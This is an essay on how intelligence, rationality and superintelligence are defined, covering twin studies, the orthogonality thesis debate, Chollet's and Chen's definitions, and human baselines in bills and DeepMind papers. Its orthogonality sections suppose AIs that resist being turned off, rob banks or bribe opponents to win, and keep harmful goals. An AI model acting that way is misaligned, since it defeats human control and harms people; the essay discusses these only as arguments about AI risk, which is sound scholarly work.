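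The latent factors for rationality and general intelligence (g) correlated at 0.54, so they shared 29 percent of their variance. Fixing the correlation at 1, as if the two were the same thing, made the model fit the data significantly worse. In another model, where g could influence all the tests, the rationality tests still had something in common that g did not explain. Part of the overlap seemed to come from attention control, the ability to hold back an automatic response, which would help with problems like the bat and ball.

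A design like this can show that two factors are distinct, but what the rationality factor means depends on the tests used to measure it. Here it rested mainly on two tests. One used problems like the one about Linda, who is described in a way that suggests she is a feminist activist. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The other test described someone picked at random from a group of, say, 996 women and 4 men, in terms that fit a male stereotype. Both tests require people to resist a stereotype, so the separate factor could partly reflect that specific skill. A third test, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule, contributed little. It was so hard that the average score was 0.74 out of 10.

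The researchers left out their fourth test, which used problems much like the virus one, because people who did better on the other tests gave answers further from the truth on this one. Guessing might explain some of this. In one problem the right answer was 67 percent, and the tempting wrong answer was 99.5 percent. Someone who had no idea and guessed 50 percent would have come closer than someone who followed the numbers to 99.5. Still, if rationality were a single ability, it should have shown up in this test too.

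Grimm and Richter (2024) found better evidence that people who do well on one rationality task tend to do well on others. They gave 299 people four tests, including measures of cognitive reflection and resistance to belief bias, the tendency to accept a bad argument because its conclusion is believable. Their analysis supported a general factor of rational thinking, alongside factors specific to particular tasks. But this general factor might be mostly g, so the finding is weaker evidence on whether rationality and intelligence are distinct.

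### The twin study

*Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability* (Bates, 2025), published in *Intelligence*, makes the strongest case for treating intelligence and rationality as one ability. Timothy Bates analysed data on 1,570 people from an Australian twin study who had taken tests of vocabulary, numerical reasoning and pattern-finding, as well as some problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). One general factor accounted for both kinds of test, and adding a separate rationality factor to his model didn't explain the scores any better.

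Researchers can study twins to look for causes that two traits share. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins about half. If one twin's IQ predicts the other twin's CRT score better in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs, some of the same genes probably influence both. Bates found that both traits were strongly heritable and that much of the overlap between them was genetic. He told the journalist Eric Dolan that irrationality is "one of the best IQ tests available" (*Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, 2025).

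That conclusion goes beyond the data, because Bates measured rationality with only a few CRT items. His study did not measure myside bias, for example, or whether the wording of a choice affects people's decisions. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) lists other problems with the CRT. The test reflects general ability as well as the habit of stopping to think, its original three-item version has low reliability, and many people have seen the questions before.

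A larger study, *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024), found that the CRT does measure something besides ability, though not much. The team included Frederick and two researchers who had argued that the CRT was just a maths test. They gave 4,407 people eight CRT problems and eight ordinary maths problems of similar difficulty. Scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.88 after correction for measurement error. Yet the CRT was better at predicting people's choices about risk and delay, such as whether they would wait for a larger reward, and their performance on trick questions that involved little or no maths.

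The researchers then told people which answers were wrong and let them try again. The average CRT score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8. The new scores predicted mathematical ability better than the original ones did, but were worse at predicting choices about risk and delay. Some people evidently had the ability to solve a problem but hadn't noticed that they needed to use it. Bates used only a few CRT items, so he could easily have missed such a small difference between ability and reflection. His study is good evidence that g strongly influences CRT scores, but weak evidence that rationality in general is nothing more than g.

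### Would a higher IQ make someone more rational?

Raising someone's intelligence would probably make them somewhat more rational, but the gain in rationality need not be as large as the gain in IQ. A person whose general intelligence is two standard deviations above average is more intelligent than about 98 percent of people. If the correlation with rationality is 0.54, as Burgoyne and colleagues estimate, the best guess is that this person's rationality is 1.08 standard deviations above average (2 × 0.54). Assuming that both traits follow a bell curve, that person is more rational than about 86 percent of people. The figure would be about 92 percent with the correlation of 0.695 that Ritchie highlights, and 76 percent with 0.35, the top of Stanovich and West's range for single tasks.

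Bates's results imply a smaller gap, at least for problems like those in the CRT. But even if g explained rationality completely, a person might raise their IQ score without increasing their g, by learning new words or practising the kinds of question in the test.

All of these studies also compare people who already differ in intelligence, and none raised anyone's intelligence to see whether they became more rational. A drug or genetic change that added 15 IQ points might therefore make someone much better at solving problems but no more likely to check the first answer that came to mind.

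## What does the definition leave out, and does it matter?

Instrumental rationality can mean coherence, which is choosing the best of one's options given one's goals and beliefs. It can also mean capability, which is getting results in many environments. The phrase "far beyond the smartest possible humans" makes sense only if it refers to capability. Neither meaning requires an agent to have good goals, and some critics think this omission undermines the best-known argument that AI is dangerous. Others would rather measure something else, such as how efficiently a system learns or how well it understands conscious experience.

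### Coherence has a low ceiling

In decision theory, a coherent agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that represents how much the agent values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an option, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

Suppose a farmer believes there is a 40 percent chance of frost tonight. Frost would destroy her £1,000 crop unless she buys a £100 cover. If every pound matters equally to her, leaving the crop uncovered means an expected loss of £400, so she should buy the cover. No agent with the same beliefs, values and options, however intelligent, could choose better.

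Even a simple device can reach this ceiling. If a thermostat set to 20 degrees reads 18 and can only switch the boiler on or off, its best choice is to switch it on. A superintelligence limited to the same reading, goal and options would do the same. People often fall below the ceiling, for example when the wording of a choice changes what they choose. An agent that never made such mistakes would be more coherent than any human, but in a simple case like the boiler, it would be no more coherent than the thermostat.

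Capability also depends on an agent's beliefs and options, which coherence takes as given. A better forecaster might discover that there will be no frost and save the £100. A chemist might invent a cheap spray that protects the crop every night. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, by the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), traces instrumental intelligence back to maximising expected utility, but describes higher intelligence as "optimisation power", the ability to earn the most reward in a larger set of environments.

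Bostrom's wording suggests both a maximum level of instrumental rationality and a scale that extends well beyond humans. He writes of "impeccable" and "full" instrumental rationality, but also of "skill" and of capacities that "far exceed" human ones. A definition that requires superintelligence to exceed humans by some margin needs the scale. Legg and Hutter's measure provides one, with AIXI at the top, although its scores depend on the choice of reference machine.

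Intelligence need not be measured by a single number. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a web page on AI risk from If Anyone Builds It, accepts that intelligence isn't one-dimensional but maintains that it still has higher levels. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, even the most capable AI systems will probably fail at some tasks that seem obvious, and such errors don't by themselves rule out outstanding general intelligence. It is therefore safer to read "far beyond" as a large lead in nearly every domain than as something like an IQ of 10,000.

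### Good planning for strange goals

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. If intelligence and final goals were the orthogonal (perpendicular) axes of a graph, a possible agent could be at almost any point. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

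The thesis depends on a narrow meaning of intelligence. If being intelligent included knowing what is worth doing, a brilliant agent that only wanted to count grains of sand might be a contradiction. Derek Parfit's imaginary man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays shows how little good sense a capable planner can have. If he had to choose on Monday between an agonising operation on Tuesday and a nearly painless one on Wednesday, he would choose the one on Tuesday.

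Parfit adds that during a Tuesday the man cares about his pain in the normal way, so he will want to cancel the operation as soon as Tuesday comes. If he is a good planner, he will foresee this on Monday and tell the surgeon to ignore him if he changes his mind. His skill at planning would then help him get an outcome that Parfit thinks it is irrational to prefer.

Bostrom argues that high intelligence would not necessarily lead an agent to discover what is worth wanting and start to want it. This follows if the philosopher David Hume was right that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone, and that action also takes a desire. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have stronger desires that override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. A machine might also be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs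 and desires.

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people move from this modest claim to much stronger ones, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. The complaint is fair when someone uses the thesis as a forecast, because the thesis rules out the idea that intelligence guarantees good behaviour but doesn't indicate which goals AI systems will have.

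### Does the argument for AI risk change the meaning of "intelligence"?

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, but they deny that it can support the usual argument for AI risk. In outline, that argument is:

1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people could not then control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction.

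They think the first premise is plausible only for general intelligence, the broad human kind, which includes thinking about what to aim for. The second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which takes the goal as given. If so, the argument is invalid because "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises. The same mistake would be to argue that Ann keeps her money in a bank, a bank is the edge of a river, and so Ann's money is beside a river.

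One way to repair the argument is to use "intelligence" to mean general intelligence in both premises. Müller and Cannon reply that the second premise then looks doubtful, because people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Someone brought up to care only about paperclips could reconsider and give up that goal.

The other repair is to use instrumental intelligence throughout, which makes the first premise doubtful. A chess program considers nothing beyond the board, however well it plays. To become dangerous, it would have to consider facts outside the game, such as that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare this ability to that of a general who gives up a battle to win the war, whereas a foot soldier just looks for good ways to follow orders. They argue that an AI with this wider view could also ask whether winning is worth what it would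 take.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imaginary, much stronger version of AlphaGo. People who worry about AI risk suppose that it could decide to rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose, but not that it could conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reason about ethics, since ethics is one of the domains in which it must excel. But to decide whether another goal would be better, it needs a standard, and until it changes its goal, that standard is its current goal. An AI with the goal of making paperclips would check whether switching to protecting ecosystems would lead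 to more paperclips. Usually switching wouldn't, so the AI would keep its goal.

Häggström also points out that intelligent agents are good at rejecting false statements. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would not come to believe that it is. Similarly, it could consider whether killing all humans would be bad. If "bad" just means "leading to fewer wins at Go", and killing all humans would not affect the number of wins, the AI would correctly conclude that doing so would not be bad.

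The comparison with the general supports Häggström. The general gives up the battle because she still wants to win the war, so she changes an intermediate goal and keeps the final one. Bostrom expects intelligent agents to do this routinely. He also describes cases where an agent would have reason to change even a final goal. For example, an agent might make itself value keeping its promises if others would only trade with an agent that truly did. In Häggström's example, a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip AI adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and offers a permanent heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The paperclip AI accepts because the deal leads to more paperclips.

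Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of this kind. The assumption would fail if there were an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and discovering it compelled the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute every part of it, and he is sceptical himself. Even if all three conditions held, they might not save humanity. If the true morality required creating as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might replace people with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

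Häggström also describes a middle position, which he credits to the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong. An agent's goals might drift as it reflects, but settle at one of a limited number of end points. Developers would then have to start an AI with goals close enough to a good end point.

Häggström's reply works best for an agent with one clear final goal. He doubts that people have such goals and thinks we change our minds partly because we are confused about what we want, so his argument is a weaker guide to how an enhanced human would behave. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that a purely instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly. Anyone who wants a definition that identifies powerful agents therefore has good reason to leave moral judgement out of it.

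### How should one choose between definitions?

Some critics object that the definition takes goals for granted. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, argue that general intelligence begins before problem-solving, when an agent works out which problems to solve. A scientist who notices an odd result and decides to investigate it has already done something intelligent. They propose to study how agents and their goals take shape, but they concede that nobody can ever speak of this "open-ended intelligence" clearly, which is a serious drawback in a definition.

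*On the universal definition of intelligence*, by Joseph Chen of the University of Tokyo, compares definitions using four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to clarify the concept of probability. Carnap thought that such a definition could be more or less satisfactory, but not right or wrong. It should be similar to the everyday concept, exact, fruitful (useful for stating general laws) and simple, though simplicity matters least. For example, people once used "fish" for sea creatures in general, including whales. Zoologists' narrower concept, which excludes whales, is less similar to the old one but more useful to science. Chen judges fruitfulness by whether researchers can test for intelligence as defined, and whether the results match performance in the real world.

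He praises Legg and Hutter's definition for its simplicity and thinks researchers can make it exact by checking how well a system copes with new tasks. But nobody can test an agent in every environment. He also finds the definition too broad, since it might cover viruses that infect several species, or tardigrades, tiny animals that survive extreme cold and pressure. This matters little for superintelligence, because neither outperforms people in virtually all domains. Chen's complaint that the definition undervalues planning is even weaker, because the agent that plans ahead gets the higher score in Legg and Hutter's playground slide example.

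### Learning efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks performance is the wrong thing to measure. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how different the new tasks are from those it has met before. If two students start with the same knowledge and practise for the same ten hours, the one who ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

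His reason is that developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of data. With enough examples, a program could master any video game by looking up the most similar situation it had seen and copying the action that worked. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. Yet within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

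Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of a single scale for all possible agents, because he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, for instance, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. He therefore wants to measure AI on tasks that matter to humans, starting from the knowledge humans are born with.

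It is uncertain whether anything could far exceed humans on this measure. In 2019 Chollet saw no reason to assume that human efficiency was the upper limit. But in a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, where further improvement is marginal once the ball is nearly round. Towell considers the argument mostly wrong. If people were already close to the limit, a machine could not be a superintelligence by this measure, even if its knowledge, speed and computing power let it outperform them at everything.

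In practice, similarly capable systems can differ greatly in efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reviews results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed to be easy for people and hard to solve from memory. Some systems with similar scores differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000, though efficiency was measured by cost, which is only a rough guide to how much a system learns from each example.

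Chen thinks Chollet's definition fails the similarity test. Many studies have found that children learn better than adults, so the definition would imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. He also sees a problem with exactness, because one student may learn faster at first and another near the end. Both worries are reasonable, but Chen misreads the definition when he criticizes it for assuming unlimited data and computing power. Chollet controls for data because an unlimited supply would let a system succeed without much intelligence.

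The definition is fruitful in that it led to a test, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the test may measure skill at one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

### Prediction and benefit

Chen himself defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions. Prediction alone isn't enough, because a man who correctly expects rain but leaves his umbrella at home gains nothing from his forecast. Or suppose two people both foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less olive oil until the price falls, while the other books oil presses cheaply and makes a fortune by renting them out at harvest time. Chen counts the second as more intelligent, although their predictions were equally good.

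He includes both slow predictions, such as those made when planning a journey, and quick ones, such as seeing that a truck is about to hit you. To benefit from these predictions, an agent has to think of possible actions and judge how good the results would be, so the definition combines something like epistemic rationality with instrumental rationality. It also excludes luck, because the benefit has to come from the prediction.

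Chen rates his own definition highly on every criterion except simplicity. He proposes to test people and machines in the same simulated world. In one task, they would predict when to hang clothes out and bring them in, and the tester would check how damp the clothes were at the end. This seems a sensible test, but the dampness score measures success at a goal, which is roughly what Legg and Hutter would measure.

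He also argues that the AI agents now in wide commercial use cannot count as intelligent, because they lack either the slower kind of prediction or a concept of benefit. The laundry test could not show this, since a machine might get the clothes dry without either of them, so his definition is less exact than he suggests.

### Conscious experience

The philosopher Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, has a much more demanding idea, which he calls "full-spectrum superintelligence". Such a mind would have to do everything on a provisional list of six:

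- combine information from different senses into a single experience of the world
- have a unified self, or something equivalent
- understand other minds' points of view
- distinguish what is important from what is trivial
- reason and solve problems in many states of consciousness, including dreams and psychedelic states
- do the kind of reasoning that IQ tests measure.

Pearce thinks growth in computing power clearly helps only with the last of these. He doubts that digital computers can have unified experiences, because he suspects the unity of human experience depends on quantum effects in the brain. He admits that this view is not mainstream. The physicist Max Tegmark has estimated that such effects would disappear within about 10^−13 seconds in a warm brain, supposedly too quickly to be useful.

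Chen doesn't discuss Pearce, but Carnap's tests are easy to apply to Pearce's list. It does well on similarity in one respect, since many people see understanding others as part of intelligence. It does badly on exactness, because an examiner would have to know what is truly important, and Pearce calls that question "hugely contentious". Researchers also have no agreed way to test whether a machine has a unified experience, which makes the definition less fruitful. The definition is also far from simple, because it has six requirements.

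An AI that only wanted paperclips would be too narrow to meet Pearce's standard. He also expects an AI with no grasp of other minds to be vulnerable to cunning humans. If so, it would fail the instrumental definition too, because people could stop it from reaching its goals. Social skill already falls within "virtually all domains", so a separate requirement for it adds little.

The requirement for conscious experience does add something. An agent that had never felt pain might predict exactly when a patient would ask for morphine and choose the right dose every time. Pearce would say that it still didn't understand pain. He may be right, but this lack of understanding would limit what the agent could achieve only if some task required feeling pain.

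## Which humans must a superintelligence surpass, and by how much?

Any definition based on success at goals needs a standard of comparison, and authors have chosen very different ones. From least to most demanding, a superintelligence might have to beat the median person, the smartest person alive, the best expert in each field, the smartest possible human, a large group of experts, or all of humanity working together.

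In a comparison across "virtually all domains", the experts in each field set a higher standard than the smartest person alive, because nobody is the best at more than a few things. A brilliant physicist would lose to a grandmaster at chess and to a professional translator at translating Korean poetry, so a machine that beat the physicist at everything might still lose to specialists in most fields.

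The statistician I. J. Good gave one of the earliest definitions in 1965, for what he called an "ultraintelligent machine". In October 2025, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a draft bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes the call for a ban, which doesn't define superintelligence, though the statement's preamble briefly does. The table compares these definitions with others, roughly in order of how demanding they are.

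| Definition | Which humans? | Margin | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, first summary (2026) | Unspecified | None: matching is enough | A broad range of domains or tasks |
| U.S. Senate bill (2025) | Unspecified | None: matching is enough | Most domains or tasks |
| Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) | "Humans" | Greatly exceeds | Virtually all domains of interest |
| Good (1965) | Anyone, "however clever" | Far surpasses | All intellectual activities |
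| *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) | All humans | Significantly outperforms | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Bostrom (1998) | The best human brains | Greatly outperforms | Practically every field |
| Yudkowsky (2016) | All humans | Significantly better, or optimal | All cognitive domains |
| Genewein and colleagues (2026) | Tens of thousands of experts together | Reliably better, and about ten times faster | Virtually all tasks and domains |

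### Comparisons with individuals

Between 1998 and 2014, Bostrom replaced "the best human brains" with "humans" in his definition of superintelligence. The change makes little difference if the margin is large enough, because a machine that greatly exceeded people in general would presumably exceed the best of them too. It matters a lot if the margin is modest. A physics professor greatly exceeds the median person at physics, and so would a machine only as good as the professor.

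Good's phrase "however clever" could cover only people who have lived, or also people who might one day exist, including enhanced ones. In the 2025 statement, outperforming "all humans" most naturally means outperforming each person separately, but it could also mean outperforming everyone combined, which is a far higher standard.

Yudkowsky uses both kinds of comparison. His standard for performance compares a superintelligence with individual humans, but he also expects that no human group, not even humanity as a whole, could predictably improve on a superintelligence's estimates. He compares this with the stock market, where a share price combines the judgements of many investors. An ordinary person with no private information can't expect to know that Microsoft's shares will rise 20 percent in six months, because investors who saw the rise coming would already have bought shares and pushed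 up the price. Yudkowsky considers it at least as implausible that a person could know better than a superintelligence.

A machine could also surpass every individual through breadth alone. If it exactly matched the experts in every profession, from medicine to law to engineering, it would have no lead over them in any field, but nobody alive could do all those jobs. Genewein and colleagues accept that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between AGI and their own much higher standard. Bostrom's 1998 definition would exclude it.

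### What the bills compare AI with

The definition of superintelligence in the Sanders and Casar bill changed within weeks. When they announced the bill on 3 September 2026, Sanders described superintelligence in a social media post as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026). Under the first summary of the bill, AI only had to match human performance across a broad range of tasks. By 23 September, when the two lawmakers unveiled the legislation, the definition covered AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) also uses "exceeds". Both versions add a separate test for AI that could disempower humanity.

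The new wording is better because a system that only equals people no longer counts, and "most domains" is harder to satisfy than "a broad range". But it still doesn't specify which people a system must surpass, or by how much.

On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he meant AGI in DeepMind's sense, Astra would be about as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks. It would then plausibly meet the bill's first wording and might narrowly miss the second, but it could still fall far short of Sanders's own description.

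The opening section of the Hawley and Blumenthal bill warns that AI is advancing toward human-level capabilities in "virtually all domains", but the bill's definition of superintelligence requires human-level performance only in "most". On performance alone, an AI could therefore qualify as a superintelligence before it reached human level in every domain. The bill's conditions about autonomy and self-modification make this less likely in practice.

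### Why DeepMind compares AI with large groups

An AI system can itself be a large group, because a developer can copy a program exactly, including everything it has learned, and run millions of copies at once. It is unclear whether those copies are one mind or millions. Genewein and colleagues avoid the question by requiring a superintelligence to do better than any human group could. They imagine recruiting this group from the whole human population and count its best possible result, whether that comes from one genius or a team of the ideal size.

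Under their full threshold, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology, education and textbooks available in 2010. It must also work faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more", so it would have a year at most. The human group is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. A group of 20,000 would put in 200,000 years of work, equal to 5,000 careers of 40 years each.

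The reference to 2010 keeps the human baseline from rising over time. People become more capable as their tools and education improve, so an engineer with a laptop can do calculations in an afternoon that once took a roomful of people weeks. If the baseline were people with whatever tools they currently have, it would rise whenever AI improved, because people use AI. In the extreme case, no AI could ever surpass humans, because they could build a superintelligence and have it do any task for them.

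Experts who started with 2010 technology and had only ten years could not do that. In 2020, the leading language model was GPT-3, which *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives as an example of an AI that was poor at maths. The time limit is as important as the starting date, because with 30 years the same group might well have built something that defeated the purpose of the definition.

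The experts could still build narrower tools, which makes the test harder to pass. Strong chess programs existed in 2010, and the group could spend its ten years writing a better one. A superintelligence would therefore have to beat the group's best program at chess, as well as its best player. But because the date is fixed, a system could pass the test and still lose to a present-day team that uses modern AI.

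Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition that needs no date, which they call "human obsolescence". Under this definition, a system is superintelligent if it does virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. Suppose an AI designs medicines, and 70 percent of its designs work. If the help of a thousand chemists raises the figure to 80 percent, people are still contributing and the AI doesn't qualify. If the figure stays at 70 percent, the AI qualifies in that field.

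They reject this for two reasons. First, it would set a higher bar than their other one, perhaps much higher, because people might keep using AI to amplify their abilities long after AI had outperformed the 2010 group. Second, they think it encourages a common oversight, which is to forget that people would still be needed to use a system for things people find useful and worthwhile, even if they could add nothing to its thinking, and so would be far from obsolete.

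The worry about an oversight is mostly an objection to the name, which could be changed. A better objection is that the bar is too high. An AI could transform science and warfare while people were still making small contributions to its work, and a definition that didn't count it as superintelligent until those contributions ended would be of little use as a warning.

### Attempts to make the margin exact

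Most of these definitions express the margin with a word such as "greatly" or "far". *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) uses a statistical test instead. Superintelligence is the top level of its scale, which is modelled on Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by how much energy they can use.

A tester sorts tasks into families, such as programming or legal work, and scores the AI and a team of experts from 0 to 1 on each task. In every family, the AI's average lead over the experts must be at least a set number of standard errors. Chojecki suggests two. The standard error is roughly how much the average lead would vary by chance if the tester picked different tasks. It equals the standard deviation of the leads on individual tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

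This test shows whether a lead is real, but not whether it is large. Suppose the AI's average lead is 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across tasks. With 25 tasks, the standard error is 0.02 (0.10 ÷ 5), so the lead is half a standard error and the AI fails. With 2,500 tasks, the standard error is 0.002 (0.10 ÷ 50), so the same lead is five standard errors and the AI passes. Given enough tasks, an AI that was barely better than the experts would count as far better.

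One of Chojecki's five other requirements does concern size. The AI's overall score, also from 0 to 1, must be two steps above that of a full AGI. In one version, each step divides the distance from a perfect score by about 2.7, so if a full AGI scored 0.90, a superintelligence would need about 0.986. But this compares the AI with a weaker AI, not with people. Another requirement is that the AI works cheaply, so a brilliant but expensive machine would fail. Chojecki also allows the tester to replace the experts with the best automated systems, in which case the standard would again change as those systems improve.

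Imas and colleagues take a geometric approach in their economic model of how people and AI form companies. Each worker has a score for each skill. In the main example, coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers score 1 and 9. A team's score for a skill is the average of its members' scores, so a team with equal numbers of each scores 5 for both. On a graph, every possible team of coders and writers lies on the straight line between the two types. With more types of people and more skills, the line becomes a solid shape, the "convex hull", which contains every combination of average scores that a human team could have.

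Imas and colleagues require a superintelligent AI to dominate this shape, not just lie outside it. Dominating means beating every possible team on every skill. An AI that scored 10 for coding and 1 for writing would lie outside the shape, because no team averages 10 for coding, but it would not dominate. A chess program is outside the human range in the same way. An AI that scored 6 for both would beat the balanced team but would not dominate either, because a coder would still be better at coding.

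An average cannot exceed the highest score in it, so dominating every team on every skill amounts to beating the best individual at each skill, which is close to Bostrom's 1998 baseline. The definition also sets no minimum margin, so in the example, an AI that scored 9.1 for both coding and writing would meet it on those two skills.

The model does, however, explain why a team can be much harder to beat than its members. If a job needs both skills, a weak skill limits the result. Imas and colleagues represent this with the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower score than an ordinary average is. A coder or a writer working alone gets 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, while the balanced team gets 5. An AI that scored 3 for both skills would beat every individual but lose to the team.

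The model also treats coordination, the ability to work well with others, as a separate skill. Bigger human groups do more work in total, but after a point each member produces less. In the example, six coders in one company produce 5.0 units of output each, while twelve produce only 4.8 each because they spend more effort keeping track of one another. So it matters that DeepMind's group is well coordinated, since tens of thousands of experts who kept misunderstanding each other would be much easier to surpass. Legg helped write both papers, which appeared within months of each other and set quite different standards.

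### Why an IQ score can't express the margin

An IQ of, say, 1,000 can't define superintelligence, because an IQ score shows how a person ranks against other people. Test designers give their questions to a large sample, rank the results, and assign scores that form a bell curve around 100. A score of 130 therefore doesn't mean that someone is 30 percent more intelligent than average.

The top score therefore depends on how many people there are. On a bell curve, one person in 8 billion is about 6.33 standard deviations above the average. With 15 points to a standard deviation, the highest-ranked person alive has an IQ of about 195 (100 + 6.33 × 15) by construction, whether they are slightly cleverer than the next person or a million times cleverer.

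An IQ of 200 would mean a rank of about one in 76 billion, and an IQ of 1,000 would mean being the best of a population far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In practice, the scale stops being useful at much lower scores, because designers try out a test on a few thousand people at most and can't reliably rank anyone beyond the best of them.

Chess ratings work better because they depend on the results of games. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent against them, and a program's rating can keep rising as long as it beats ever stronger opponents. Few other fields have contests like this. DeepMind's approach of measuring the margin in people and years makes sense in almost any field, and it has no ceiling, since one can always ask about a million experts or a hundred years.

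### Should people be the yardstick at all?

Some researchers object to measuring AI against people at all. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026), argues that people seem general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Evolution made people good at what survival required, such as crossing rough ground or recognising a face. Chess feels harder than walking, but it was much easier to automate.

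Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player in history. They argue that he is good at chess only compared with other people, since it is now fairly easy to write a program that plays far better. Beating Carlsen might therefore show only that a machine is better than a species that is bad at chess.

Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, say the brain is general in the sense that, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention and can deal with only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

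They would rather aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills, an idea close to Chollet's. Unlike Chollet, they don't want to benchmark progress against human intelligence, because they think this would restrict AI to human tasks and human ways of doing them.

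But their definition still refers to exceeding humans, so it needs a baseline as much as the others do. Learning to beat the median person at chess, for example, is much easier than learning to beat Magnus Carlsen. They also admit they haven't defined which tasks are useful.

Their argument is a good reason not to call human intelligence general, but a weaker reason to stop comparing machines with people. The Celsius scale sets zero at the freezing point of water, which has no special place in physics but matters to anyone with pipes or crops. In the same way, people who worry about superintelligence want to know whether a machine could outwit them, and human ability is the right standard for that question, even if it is low by other standards.

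### Where AI stands in late 2026

No single test covers virtually all domains, so the evidence comes from particular fields. In the narrowest fields, AI already meets even the highest baseline. All the world's chess players, working together without computers, would almost certainly lose to a good chess program.

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, AI has overtaken the best human experts on some famous problems. Besides the Navier–Stokes result, Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by OpenAI and Anthropic systems. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999, was that the time needed to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The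 Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Genewein and colleagues also mention a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Leading researchers in these fields had not achieved any of these results, so AI now meets the baseline of the best experts for solving well-defined problems, at least some of the time. The results are weaker evidence about other parts of a mathematician's work, such as deciding which questions are worth asking.

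AI has also done programming work faster than any individual could. It converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In a separate project, it found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, checked them and drafted fixes.

The smartest possible human is a harder baseline to apply because no such person is available to test. The best substitute is a problem that many gifted people failed to solve over a long period. The Exponential Time Hypothesis stood for more than 25 years before the machine-checked refutation, so perhaps even the smartest possible human would have failed to refute it, though this is a guess about someone who has never existed.

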